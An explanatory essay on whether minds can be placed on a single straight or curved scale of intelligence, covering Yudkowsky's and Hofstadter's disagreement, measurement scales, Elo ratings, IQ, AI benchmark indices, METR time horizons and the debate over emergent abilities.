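# Is the scale of intelligence straight or curved, and could a much smarter mind still deal with humans?

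## Where does the question come from, and what could be curved?

The scale of intelligence is an informal picture in which minds stand along one line in order of ability. A mouse is near the low end, followed by a chimpanzee, an ordinary person, and then a genius, nearly always Albert Einstein. Most people accept this order but disagree about whether the gap between an ordinary person and Einstein is large or small compared with the gap between a chimpanzee and a person, and about how much room there is beyond Einstein. The dispute began among people thinking about artificial intelligence, but it would also apply to an alien or a biologically enhanced human. It draws on psychology, philosophy and the theory of measurement. The practical worry is whether humans could talk to, trade with or understand a mind far more able than their own.

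### Two drawings of one line

Much of the argument goes back to a pair of rival drawings in a short essay of 2008, *My Childhood Role Model*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and its dangers. On one of them mouse, chimpanzee, "village idiot", average human, college professor and Einstein stand at even distances. On the other, which is Yudkowsky's own, the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all crowd together near the left end, the last two almost touching, and the line runs on to the right with nobody on it. (The "village idiot" is the proverbial simpleton whom everyone in the village knows, and most people who use the drawing do not mean someone with a severe impairment.)

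Yudkowsky drew the even line to represent other people's view. Carl Shulman, another writer on the future of AI, had observed that some academics who discuss transhumanism seem to have such a scale in mind. Transhumanism is the idea that technology could take people beyond present human limits. Yudkowsky also put a "transhuman" on the line, to the left of Einstein, presumably as a joke at the academics' expense. Nobody in the essay defends the even line. The nearest thing to a worked version is in Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), which scores rats at 10, chimpanzees at 30, the village idiot at 60, average humans at 100 and Einstein at 200. Alexander made these numbers up to illustrate a point about the speed of AI progress, and warned in capital letters that IQ does not work this way.

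Yudkowsky argues that humans sit close together on the scale of intelligence. People deal socially only with other humans, so the range from the village idiot to Einstein seems like the whole scale to them, a view he calls parochial. He points out that both men have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. Einstein may have had a few minor genetic differences, which Yudkowsky likens to engine tweaks, but the two men's brains are far closer in design to each other than either is to a chimpanzee's.

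The list of brain parts is weak evidence by itself, because chimpanzees have all three too. Yudkowsky (2006) made a better argument earlier, in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, borrowing it from evolutionary psychology. Suppose a complicated organ needs ten genes working together, and half the population carries each gene. If the genes spread independently, only one animal in 1,024 (two to the tenth power) gets the full set, so a gene that is useful only alongside the other nine brings almost no advantage until the others are common. Complicated machinery therefore ends up shared by a whole sexually reproducing species, and individuals differ only in minor details. One robin may have smoother feathers than another, but both have wings. From this he concluded that the range from village idiot to Einstein "fits into a small dot on the range from amoeba to human".

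This is decent evidence that human brains share a design, but it doesn't show how much a small difference in construction changes what a brain can do. A loose wire can stop a radio from playing, even though its design is the same as that of a working radio.

Yudkowsky also writes that a chimpanzee could not tell Einstein from the village idiot, and that our own descendants may not see much of a difference either. This is a useful corrective to vanity, but it is weak evidence that the two are close together, because the chimpanzee may miss the difference only because of its own limits. It presumably couldn't tell Einstein's reasoning from that of a computer the size of a planet either, and Yudkowsky places those two very far apart.

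Some of what Yudkowsky puts in the empty stretch to the right of Einstein is science fiction: a "Jupiter Brain" (the planet-sized computer), and Deep Thought, the machine in Douglas Adams's comic novels that deduced the existence of rice pudding and income tax before anyone had connected it to its data. He admits that this is "the logical fallacy of generalization from fictional evidence", and says that he met the idea of a Jupiter Brain at the age of twelve. His second argument doesn't depend on fiction. Evolution shaped the human brain for hunting and for arguing over shares of the meat, and physics is a recent and awkward use of it. Most people need their full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. If an important insight takes five minutes, a person awake for sixteen hours a day has time for 5,760 of them a month, and nobody comes close to having that many. An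 organ so badly suited to research is unlikely to be the best possible one. That seems right, and it supports the claim that a mind could be smarter than Einstein, but it doesn't show how much a mind would gain from being smarter.

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, saw the drawing at the 2006 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. He told Yudkowsky that it seemed wrong and that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky reports that he was speechless, since Hofstadter was one of his childhood heroes. He attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap between people who had grown up with imaginary superminds and people who hadn't. The essay does not report any reasons Hofstadter gave.

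Contributions to theoretical physics could serve as such a measure. An average person scores zero, as a chimpanzee does, while Einstein scores extremely high. Yudkowsky's follow-up essay, *Einstein's Superpowers*, partly answers this by objecting to the habit of treating Einstein as magical. He credits Julian Barbour's history of physics with curing him of the habit, because it showed how much earlier controversy Einstein knew about when he took up his problem. If much of Einstein's achievement came from the state of physics in 1905, the gap in achievement overstates the gap in intelligence. But this only corrects Hofstadter's measure. If we instead count the things nearly every adult does without effort, such as speaking a language or following a story, Einstein and the village idiot score nearly the same, and the chimpanzee scores far lower. Hofstadter and Yudkowsky may each have been right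 about the quantity he had in mind.

### Straight or curved, compared with what?

A straight line on a graph relates two quantities. The drawings have only a single row of names with no unit, so calling them "linear" or "curved" means nothing until someone specifies both axes. People have meant at least three different things by these words.

The *spacing* of minds is how far apart they are on a chosen scale of ability, which is what the drawings show. Spacing can be "curved" only in the sense that the gaps are uneven.

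The *input curve* is how ability rises with what goes into it, such as neurons, computation or data. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that every tenfold increase in computation and data adds the same amount of ability, so each step takes ten times as much as the one before. It concludes that the "IQ 3000" one sometimes reads about is highly implausible, and may be physically impossible even for a civilisation that commands the whole energy output of a star.

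The *payoff curve* is how results in the world rise with ability. One reader of that post asked about this curve, suspecting that its author took the payoff to be roughly proportional. The reader pointed out that even among humans, the curve depends on the task. Extra ability brings less than proportional gains on some tasks and exponential gains on others. Other tasks have a *threshold*, a level of ability below which a person basically can't do the task at all.

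It also depends on the kind of extra ability. *Superintelligence 5*, part of an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person sped up tenfold would find it in a tenth of the time. Ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one. It is not obvious what it would mean to multiply the quality of someone's thinking by ten.

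Football has a payoff curve that is *steep at the top*, meaning that small gains in ability at that level bring large gains in results. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the greatest players are only slightly better than ordinary professionals on anything that can be physically measured. Zinedine Zidane did not run ten times faster or kick ten times harder than they did. Yet the best players differ from the rest by factors of ten or more in championships and lifetime earnings. The record of prizes fits two explanations. One is that football is a tournament, in which marginally better players take nearly all the prizes. The other is that small advantages in each skill compound into a huge difference in overall ability.

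The following invented measurements of four minds, A to D, show how much these three things can differ from one another.

| Mind | Test score | Units of computation used | Inventions in a lifetime | Times it gives the right change, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 20 | 10 | 1 | 96 |
| C | 30 | 100 | 20 | 99 |
| D | 40 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

The spacing of the same four minds depends on the measure. They are evenly spaced by test score, as on the everyday line. A line based on inventions puts A, B and C close together at the left and D far to the right, which is Hofstadter's picture. A line based on correct change puts A alone at the left and the other three almost touching, which is how Yudkowsky draws a chimpanzee beside humans.

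The two curves also bend in opposite directions. Between A and B, nine extra units of computation raise the test score by ten points, while between C and D the same gain takes 900 units, so the input curve flattens. But those last ten points bring 980 further inventions, where the first ten brought one, so the payoff curve is steep at the top, at least for inventing. Overall, each extra unit of computation yields about a tenth of an invention between A and B and slightly more than one between C and D. Someone who knew only that ability grows with the logarithm of computation might have predicted disappointing results. In this made-up world, that prediction would have been wrong for inventing but right for giving change.

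Arguments about the speed of AI progress often switch between these quantities. In Alexander's illustration, computers gain two points a year, so they need fifty years to get from the average human to Einstein. On the crowded line, the same steady pace would carry them past both almost at once. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* describes this second inference, in which machines cross the human band "in a blink", and rejects it outright. Whatever the record of machines against human players and workers turns out to show, the inference assumes that equal distances on the page take equal effort to cross, which is a claim about the input curve that neither drawing contains.

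### What kind of number would it take?

The test scores in the table are evenly spaced because of how the examiner marked the test. If a second examiner gave more credit for the hardest questions, the scores might be 10, 12, 15 and 40. The order would be the same, but D would be far ahead of the rest. We can't tell which examiner is right about the gaps without knowing what sort of scale a test score is.

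An *ordinal* scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race, where first and second may be a fraction of a second apart and second and third a minute apart. An *interval* scale also has equal steps. On the Celsius scale, for example, the step from 10°C to 20°C is the same increase in temperature as the step from 20°C to 30°C. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because 0°C is the freezing point of water, not an absence of heat. A *ratio* scale has equal steps and a true zero. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, and on it 10°C and 20°C are about 283 and 293, so the warmer temperature is about 3.5 per cent higher.

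Different claims about minds require different kinds of scale. "Einstein was more able than the average person" requires only a ranking. "Einstein is closer to the village idiot than the village idiot is to a chimpanzee" compares two gaps, so it requires a scale with equal steps. "Ten times as intelligent" requires both equal steps and a true zero. Both drawings make claims that compare gaps, but nobody who drew either line said where the equal steps would come from.

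The same problem affects graphs that look much more scientific. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares two popular charts of AI progress. One plots a composite score from many tests and looks like a shallow straight line. The other curves upward. It plots the *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI system completes with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The essay argues that these are essentially the same chart with the vertical axis stretched. That is a strong claim, and it depends on how the makers of each chart built their scale. If it is right, a reader who takes the first chart as proof of steady progress and a reader who takes the second as proof of an explosion are disagreeing about a choice of units.

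Another use of "linear" causes a good deal of confusion. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue against "linear models of intelligence", meaning models that put all minds on one dimension, because AI combines superhuman performance on some tasks with subhuman performance on others. Expertium (2025), in *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, wants people to give up such graphs for much the same reason, citing a chatbot that could write computer code but produced 401 words when asked for exactly 269. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that people can misread these graphs, as they can many diagrams, but can still learn something from them. Yudkowsky's side has since conceded part of the point. *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to his 2025 book with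 Nate Soares, grants that intelligence is not a single number but holds that there is still a clear gap between humans and chimpanzees. One can accept that without knowing how wide the gap is, and whether minds fit on one line is a separate question from how they would be spaced along it.

### Why the shape might matter for dealings between minds

People care about the drawings mostly because of what they seem to imply about whether the much smarter minds on the right-hand side could deal with humans. If humans are to some smarter mind as ants are to humans, conversation looks pointless. In a talk on the scale of possible intelligences at the 2009 Singularity Summit, Anna Salamon asked her audience to imagine trying to teach quantum physics to cats. Even a patient teacher would fail, and on this view a smarter mind would have the same trouble teaching humans.

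The rival view is that humans have already passed the last threshold that matters. A more able mind would then be quicker, better informed and less prone to error, perhaps enormously so, but a human with enough time could follow anything it had to explain. *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, another LessWrong text, illustrates both possibilities with board games. AlphaZero plays chess far better than any human, but people can still watch its games and see what it is doing. Davidmanheim is less sure about move 37, a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo. It may be beyond human understanding, or it may belong to a new style that experts can learn once they rethink some of what they know about Go.

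Neither view follows from the spacing alone. Humans could understand a mind very far to the right if there is no threshold for understanding in between, and they could be unable to understand one quite near them if there is.

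## Can any measurement show whether the scale is straight or curved?

The examiner who gave extra credit for the hardest questions changed the gaps between the four minds' scores but not their order. Any rule that turns higher scores into higher scores keeps the order, but most such rules change the gaps. For example, scores of 1, 2 and 3 are evenly spaced. Squaring them gives 1, 4 and 9, with the larger gap at the top, while taking their logarithms gives 0, 0.30 and 0.48, with the larger gap at the bottom.

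The same trick can straighten any record of continual improvement. Suppose chess programs improved unevenly for fifty years, and we score each one by the year in which the best program of the day first reached its strength. A program as good as the best one of 1997 scores 1997, and the top score rises by exactly one point a year. This scoring is silly, but it ranks every program correctly, so the ranking alone gives no reason to reject it. A scale is straight or curved only relative to a unit, so anyone who calls it straight or curved has to defend their choice of unit.

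Some changes of unit preserve the relative sizes of differences. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies every temperature by 1.8 and adds 32, so the rise from 100°C to 120°C is twice the rise from 20°C to 30°C on both scales. A change that stretches one part of the scale more than another can alter that ratio.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) describes two steps between a test result and what people want to know. The first goes from the result to the trait the test measures, and the second goes from that trait to what people care about. Both steps are short for sprinting, where someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional. They are longer for most abilities. If Anna gets six maths questions out of ten right and Ben gets four, Anna is probably better at maths, but nobody would conclude that she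 is 50% better. Test results rank people correctly if each step is roughly reliable, but they show how far apart people are only if both steps are nearly exact.

### Three chess players

Chess seems to offer a trustworthy unit, because its measure of playing strength, the *Elo rating*, rests on thousands of games. A player rated 400 points higher than an opponent can expect to score ten points for every one the opponent scores, with a draw counting as half a point each. In general, a lead of d rating points means expected scores in the ratio 10^(d/400) to 1.

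Critics of Yudkowsky's crowded line argue that in chess, Magnus Carlsen, for many years the world's top-rated player, stands much further above the median player than the median player stands above a hopeless one. Rough ratings are 0 for someone who moves at random, 1,000 for the median person who plays chess at all, and 2,850 for Carlsen. (The 0 is a coincidence of how the ratings work out and does not mark an absence of skill.) In points, Carlsen's lead over the median player is 1.85 times the median player's lead over the random mover. In odds, it is 133 times as large, because a lead of 1,000 points means odds of about 316 to 1 and a lead of 1,850 points means odds of about 42,000 to 1.

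Both calculations are correct. The argument for using points is that distances on a line have to add up. The gap from the random mover to Carlsen should equal the sum of the two smaller gaps, and in points it does, because 1,000 plus 1,850 is 2,850. Odds multiply instead. Carlsen's odds against the random mover are about 13 million to 1, which is the product of 316 and 42,000, not their sum. Treating odds as distances also leads to a contradiction. Carlsen's lead over the median player would be 133 times as large as the median player's lead over the random mover, yet two steps up from the median player, each the size of that smaller lead, reach a rating of 3,000, which is above Carlsen's.

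This is a good reason not to draw odds as lengths, but it does not prove that Elo points are the right unit, because the same information can be put on a line in another way. In the *Bradley–Terry model*, from which Elo ratings derive, every player has a strength, and the odds between two players are the ratio of their strengths. This scale has a true zero, since a player of strength zero would always lose to everyone. "Twice as strong" means having twice the odds against any opponent. If the random mover has a strength of 1, the median player has 316 and Carlsen about 13.3 million. Distances between strengths add up, and the gap between the median player and Carlsen is 42,000 times as large as the gap between the random mover and the median player.

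Expected scores against a fixed opponent make respectable scales too, and they produce different pictures again.

| Measure | Random mover | Median player | Carlsen | Upper gap divided by lower gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | 0 | 1,000 | 2,850 | 1.85 |
| Bradley–Terry strength | 1 | 316 | 13.3 million | about 42,000 |
| Expected score against the median player | 0.3% | 50% | 99.998% | about 1 |
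| Expected score against the random mover | 50% | 99.7% | 99.99999% | about 0.006 |

Every row follows from the same three ratings. Plotted by strength, Carlsen is far to the right, where Hofstadter wanted Einstein. Plotted by score against a random mover, he is very close to the median player, which is how Yudkowsky draws Einstein and the village idiot. Scores against the median player space the players evenly.

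Elo points have one advantage over the percentages, which is that a hundred extra points improve a player's odds by the same factor against every opponent, weak or strong. If someone gains 50 points from solving puzzles and another 50 from studying openings, it makes sense to say that the two together brought twice the improvement of either. But this is an improvement in the logarithm of the odds of winning, which may not be the same thing as ability.

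In chess, winning is very nearly the same as skill, because being good at chess mostly means beating people at it. But the odds of winning are still an imperfect measure. The best engines now never lose to a human, which by that measure would make them infinitely better. Lewis finds this hard to accept, since much of their dominance comes from never making a clear mistake, and avoiding mistakes shouldn't count for everything.

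Elo ratings are a worse fit outside games. Lewis imagines two job applicants, Alice and Bob, of whom Alice is 10% more productive. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will pick Alice nearly every time, but one who can detect only differences of 50% will pick her little more than half the time. If applicants had Elo ratings for winning jobs, Alice would be far ahead of Bob with the first employer and almost level with him with the second, even though neither applicant's productivity had changed. A lopsided record may therefore mean a large difference in ability, or a small difference and a contest that is very good at detecting it. An AI system that beats another in 99.9% of programming contests has odds of about 1,000 to 1, but that doesn't make it a thousand times better at programming.

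### How IQ gets its equal steps

An IQ score is based on how someone ranks against other people, though IQ seems to offer the general scale with even steps that chess ratings lack. In a classical IQ test, the examiners count correct answers, then keep only the ranking. They fit the ranks to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15 points. Someone who does better than about 84% of people gets 115, someone who beats about 98% gets 130, and about one person in 740 gets 145 or more.

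Suppose the median person answers 30 questions correctly on some test, the person at the 84th percentile answers 40, and the person at the 98th answers 44. The first gap is ten questions and the second is four. By convention, these people get IQ scores of 100, 115 and 130, so both gaps become 15 points, whatever the difference in what the three people can do.

The zero point of the IQ scale is also a convention, so an IQ of 160 does not mean that a person is 1.6 times as intelligent as the average person. The bell curve does not show that human abilities must lie close together, because test designers scale the scores to fit it. A claim that IQ rises with the logarithm of computation relies on the same conventional units.

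IQ still predicts school results and job performance fairly well, and for most such purposes a ranking is enough. But it can't show whether the benefits of intelligence grow in proportion to intelligence or faster. If earnings rose faster and faster with IQ, the reason might be that extra intelligence brings growing rewards. It might equally be that the rewards are proportional and each IQ point near the top stands for more intelligence than a point near the middle. Joel Michell, a critic of psychological measurement, argues more generally that his colleagues assume mental traits are quantities and then build that assumption into their tests.

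### Scoring people and questions together

*Item response theory* is a more ambitious approach. It is a family of test models in which the chance of solving an item depends on the solver's ability minus the item's difficulty. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses a relative of it for the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines results from many AI benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the formula:

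score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the AI model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, α, measures how sharply the benchmark separates models whose capability is near its difficulty. The link function σ is an S-shaped curve, usually σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), that converts any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

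If α is 1, a model that scores 27% is one unit below the benchmark and a model that scores 88% is two units above it, so they are three units apart. Scores of 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% are spaced one unit apart, although the gaps between them shrink from 23 percentage points to 7. Ho and colleagues worked backwards from 1,324 known scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced those scores. The mathematics is nearly the same as Elo's, with benchmarks as the opponents.

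The zero and unit size are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues gave a benchmark called WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at about 2.65. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, records that the published index instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. This kind of change is harmless, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

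The choice of σ is different, because it sets the intervals. With the usual S-curve, the step from 50% to 88% is twice the step from 27% to 50%. With a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, it is about 1.65 times as large. According to Lewis, Epoch's researchers compared these two options and found that they fit the data almost equally well, with R² values of 0.864 and 0.868 (where 1 is a perfect fit). Chess had enough games to tell two curves apart. Statisticians there replaced a link function based on the bell curve with the one used now, because weaker players were winning more often than the bell curve predicted.

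The choice between these two curves has little effect on the broad trend. A more serious weakness is that the method assumes every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape, only shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, it can rank models but not measure how far apart they are. The slopes can also cause errors, because people design benchmarks around the models they currently want to tell apart. If new benchmarks distinguish models more and more finely, ordinary progress can look like a surge unless the fitted slopes account for this change exactly. School testing has a similar problem. When psychologists join tests for different ages into one scale, whether children's progress seems to speed up or slow down depends on how they join them.

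Lewis also describes a problem, taken from Michell, with perfect questions, each of which everyone above a certain ability gets right and everyone below it gets wrong. Someone who passes the first ten is better than someone who passes only the first nine, but the answers don't show how far apart questions nine and ten are. The scale's equal steps come from questions that people sometimes get right and sometimes get wrong. It is a little suspicious that making the questions perfect would remove the distances from the scale. The best reply is that a question carries more information when the chance of success rises gradually with ability than when it jumps at a threshold, provided that the occasional failures reflect ability and aren't just noise.

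### Two charts of the same progress

One of the two popular charts of AI progress, the Epoch index, is nearly straight. In their 2025 data, Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. The other chart, from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, shows time horizons and bends upwards.

Ho and colleagues also found a formula that converts one measure into the other:

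time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

It fits well, with an R² of 0.85. On their scale, GPT-4's capability of 1.60 corresponds to a horizon of about 4 minutes, and GPT-5's 2.65 to about three hours. Each gain of 0.19 units doubles the horizon anywhere on the scale. So if a line of models improves steadily on the index, its horizon in minutes grows exponentially.

METR's method leads to the same conclusion. It estimates the chance that a model completes a task with an S-curve much like Epoch's, but it measures difficulty by the logarithm of the time the task takes a human. The model's ability is then the logarithm of its time horizon. Charting the horizon in minutes, as METR does, undoes the logarithm. Lewis found that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to completing about 6% more of METR's tasks, and that a plot of the percentage of tasks completed looks much like METR's chart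 on a logarithmic axis.

The choice of unit matters when people compare leaps in capability. In January 2026 METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. It later put the next version, Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, or 720 minutes. That is a gain of 400 minutes, more than all earlier AI research had achieved put together, but it is about 1.2 doublings. Between the two estimates, METR made a correction that lowered the values of recent models by up to 20%, so the exact comparison is unreliable. Lewis uses 293 and 719 minutes and gets the same result. He finds it absurd that one new version should count for more than all the progress from Turing to Opus 4.5, and takes this as evidence that minutes are a poor unit for capability.

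That is a strong point against minutes, though it relies on intuition. The same is true of any exponential curve. If something doubles every six months, it has grown more in the last seven months than in all its previous history. A defender of minutes could say that human intuition is at fault, as it is with brightness and loudness, which people perceive on a roughly logarithmic scale. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so if an AI system can do jobs twice as long, somebody may well get twice as much out of it.

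Lewis suggests that AI progress measured in minutes looks exponential because the time a person needs for a task may grow exponentially with the task's difficulty relative to that person's ability. A child takes far longer over a times table than an adult does, and an adult would need weeks with the textbooks to answer an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics can do in an afternoon. Studies of response times support this, and METR found that its own engineers did some of its tasks about ten times faster than the people it had hired for comparison. If so, a "two-hour task" takes two hours only for a certain sort of worker, and the exponential comes from how humans slow down on hard problems, so AI systems could have been improving at a constant rate all along.

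A change in the slope of a trend is harder to establish than the trend itself. Ho and colleagues found that progress on their scale sped up around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. METR's time horizons also began to grow faster at about that time, but Lewis suspects that the two measurements share a fault, so their agreement may not be independent confirmation. In 2024 developers began to release "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and benchmark designers began to write many more tests of reasoning. Lewis estimates that the newer benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. METR's suite combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and the speed-up in its scores occurs near the point where the two sets meet.

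An oddity in METR's results supports Lewis's explanation. Changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds at every short task it failed lowers its estimated time horizon by about a quarter. The extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it reaches 50% success at a shorter task length. If doing better can lower a model's score, something is wrong with the measure's spacing. Still, Lewis calls his explanation far from conclusive, and the acceleration may be real. Ho and colleagues are also cautious. When they tested their detection method on artificial data with no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average.

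### Jumps that vanished, and some that did not

Researchers have already argued at length about whether a feature of AI progress came from the models or from the units used to measure them. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that language models had "emergent" abilities, which were absent in small models and appeared suddenly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers.

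For example, suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer, and a model's chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 70% to 90% as the model grows. If the digits are independent, its chance of getting the whole answer right goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. A researcher who counts only perfect answers sees almost nothing and then a leap, while one who gives credit for each digit sees steady improvement. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives a simpler case in which an underlying score rises with the logarithm of the model's size, but the benchmark result jumps from 0 to 1 because it records only whether the score has passed a threshold.

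When Schaeffer and his colleagues replotted the reported jumps with continuous measures, most became smooth. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that Schaeffer's team accepted some jumps could be real, and later work has found possible examples.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested the 2023 explanation on two multiple-choice exams. Because all-or-nothing marking could hide gradual progress, the researchers also recorded the probability each model gave to the correct answer. Performance still started to improve only after the model's training loss, its average error in predicting text, had fallen below a certain level. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models learned addition from different random starting points. Their results on longer sums fell into separate clusters,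 even when the researchers replaced all-or-nothing marking with a continuous measure of error. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, small language models changed abruptly on several continuous measures at once.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, also questions the sceptics' test for a jump. If four models of increasing size scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the results would fall below the sceptics' cut-off for emergence, although most people would call the last step a jump.

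These replies matter for the scale of intelligence because a threshold, unlike the shape of a curve, remains under any change of units that keeps scores in the same order. If every model below some level performs exactly alike on a task and models above it do better, new units can make the rise steeper or gentler, but they can't turn the flat stretch into a slope. The sceptics' point was that a test may be too coarse to register progress on the flat part, which the continuous measures in the multiple-choice study addressed. The evidence now suggests that some apparent jumps are products of scoring and others are real, so each claim needs to be checked separately.

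The smooth measure is not always the one people should care about. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the choice of measure also depends on what it means to master the task. A bank transfer with nine of the ten account digits correct goes to the wrong account. A smooth rise in correct digits and a sudden rise in successful transfers can both be real, and the curve for successful transfers is a payoff curve.

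### What could justify a unit?

Temperature once had the same problem. Early thermometers relied on the expansion of liquids, but mercury and alcohol expand in slightly different ways. Two thermometers that match at freezing and boiling give different readings in between, and checking which liquid expands evenly seems to require an already trusted thermometer. Lewis cites Hasok Chang's history *Inventing Temperature*, which describes how scientists solved this over a long period by improving instruments and theory together. Thermodynamics eventually provided a definition of temperature that has a true zero and doesn't depend on any particular liquid. It defines the ratio of two temperatures as the ratio of the heat that an ideal engine takes in at one to the heat it gives off at the other.

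One reader of *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objected that even the Kelvin scale isn't the only reasonable one. Going from 10 to 100 kelvin might count as the same step as going from 100 to 1,000, and anyone who works with quantum computers knows that removing one degree near absolute zero is much harder than cooling a room from 285 to 284 kelvin. This is true, but physicists can say that the last degrees take more effort to remove only because their unit of temperature doesn't depend on effort. Nobody has yet measured the distance between minds separately from the inputs needed to produce them.

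There is at least one recent attempt to find such a unit. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, measures the difficulty of a puzzle by the amount of searching it takes to solve. The puzzles are sequences to continue. One of them starts H, H, L, B, B, C, and the rule is to take the first letter of each chemical element's symbol. The difficulty of an item, in bits, is the smallest possible value of this sum:

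difficulty = information in a hint that gives away the pattern + log₂(steps needed to work out the answer)

A reference AI model supplies both numbers. A hint adds few bits if the model assigns it a high probability after seeing the sequence. Each extra bit doubles the search, so the unit's meaning does not depend on how many people or machines solve the puzzle. A model's ability is the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time.

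The results are promising for such a new test. Across twelve AI models and 51 puzzles, success fell as calculated difficulty rose, with a correlation of −0.79. Ability in bits also agreed fairly well with the Epoch index, with a correlation of 0.76 across the ten models that appear in both. The strongest of the twelve models, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from a two-thirds success rate to one-third as difficulty rose from 129 to 190 bits. The hardest puzzle had a difficulty of 380 bits.

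But Hernández-Orallo's claim that these bits form a ratio scale is still hard to accept in full. The numbers depend on the reference model. Claude Haiku 4.5 comes out ahead of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with one reference and behind it with another, partly because different puzzles pass the quality checks. With a unit of ability, the order should at least stay the same when the instrument changes. The test also has the same choice of axis as chess. Ability can be counted in bits, which add, or in search steps, which multiply, so a gain of ten bits is either a modest improvement or the ability to search a thousand times as far. Bits are more convenient for the same reasons that Elo points are. But they are a unit of puzzle-solving, and it is as hard as before to get from that to a measure of intelligence in general.

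A less demanding approach is to ask only which gaps are larger, not by how much. People can sometimes judge this without a unit. Lewis's example is democracy, where the gap between the United States and North Korea is plainly larger than the gap between Iceland and the United States. Yudkowsky's drawing requires only this kind of judgement. The approach works when everyone has roughly the same idea of what they are comparing, but otherwise it soon fails. Few people could say whether China is further from Turkey on democracy than Turkey is from Norway. Hofstadter and Yudkowsky disagreed about which gap between the same three minds was larger, so theirs seems to be one of the harder cases.

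For some purposes, we can leave ability out and use things we can count, such as computing operations, working hours, patients cured and money earned. If ten times as much computation cures a hundred times as many patients, the relation between computation and cures curves upwards, however we number the ability in between. Lewis thinks economic measures are the least bad summary of AI progress because people already know why they care about them, but using these measures doesn't make it any safer to extrapolate trends. Another reader of his essay pointed out that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its recent rate, it would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years.

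## Can minds be ranked on one line at all?

Changing the unit of an intelligence scale changes the gaps between minds but not their order. Many critics of the scale doubt that all minds can be ordered this way. When they call the scale "linear", they mean that it puts all minds in a single ranking, whatever the distances between them.

Two abilities are enough to make it hard to rank minds on one line. Suppose Ada scores 8 out of 10 at navigation and 4 at arithmetic, while Ben scores 5 and 6. The scores alone don't determine who is more able overall, because that depends on how much each ability counts. If both count equally, Ada leads by 12 to 11, but if arithmetic counts double, Ben leads by 17 to 16. Ada leads only if navigation gets more than 40% of the weight.

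If Cleo scores 9 and 7, she beats both of them under any weights, so some pairs of minds have an order even when others don't. But beating someone on every ability becomes rare as the list of abilities grows. If ten abilities varied independently, only one in 512 randomly chosen pairs of people would include someone who beat the other on all ten. Whether a single line is a fair summary therefore depends heavily on whether abilities are correlated, which researchers can measure.

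### The case against one line

Technology writer Kevin Kelly argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his website, The Technium, that minds can't be ranked on one line. He asks how one would rank eight animals, among them an octopus, a parrot, a squirrel and a gorilla, from least to most intelligent. Nobody has a measure that could do this. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could come close to doing, though it is unintelligent in other ways. Kelly thinks the ladder of intelligence is as mistaken as the old ladder of evolution, since every living species has an equally long line of ancestors. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

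Kelly's squirrel example shows that this goes too far. If "better than humans at remembering locations" makes sense, so does "better than humans at each of the thousand things they care about most". Kelly doubts any mind could fit that description, arguing that engineers can't optimise every dimension at once and that a machine that does everything will lose to specialists. But that trade-off applies when resources are fixed. A modern phone beats a 1990s pocket calculator at arithmetic and nearly everything else because it has vastly more computing power.

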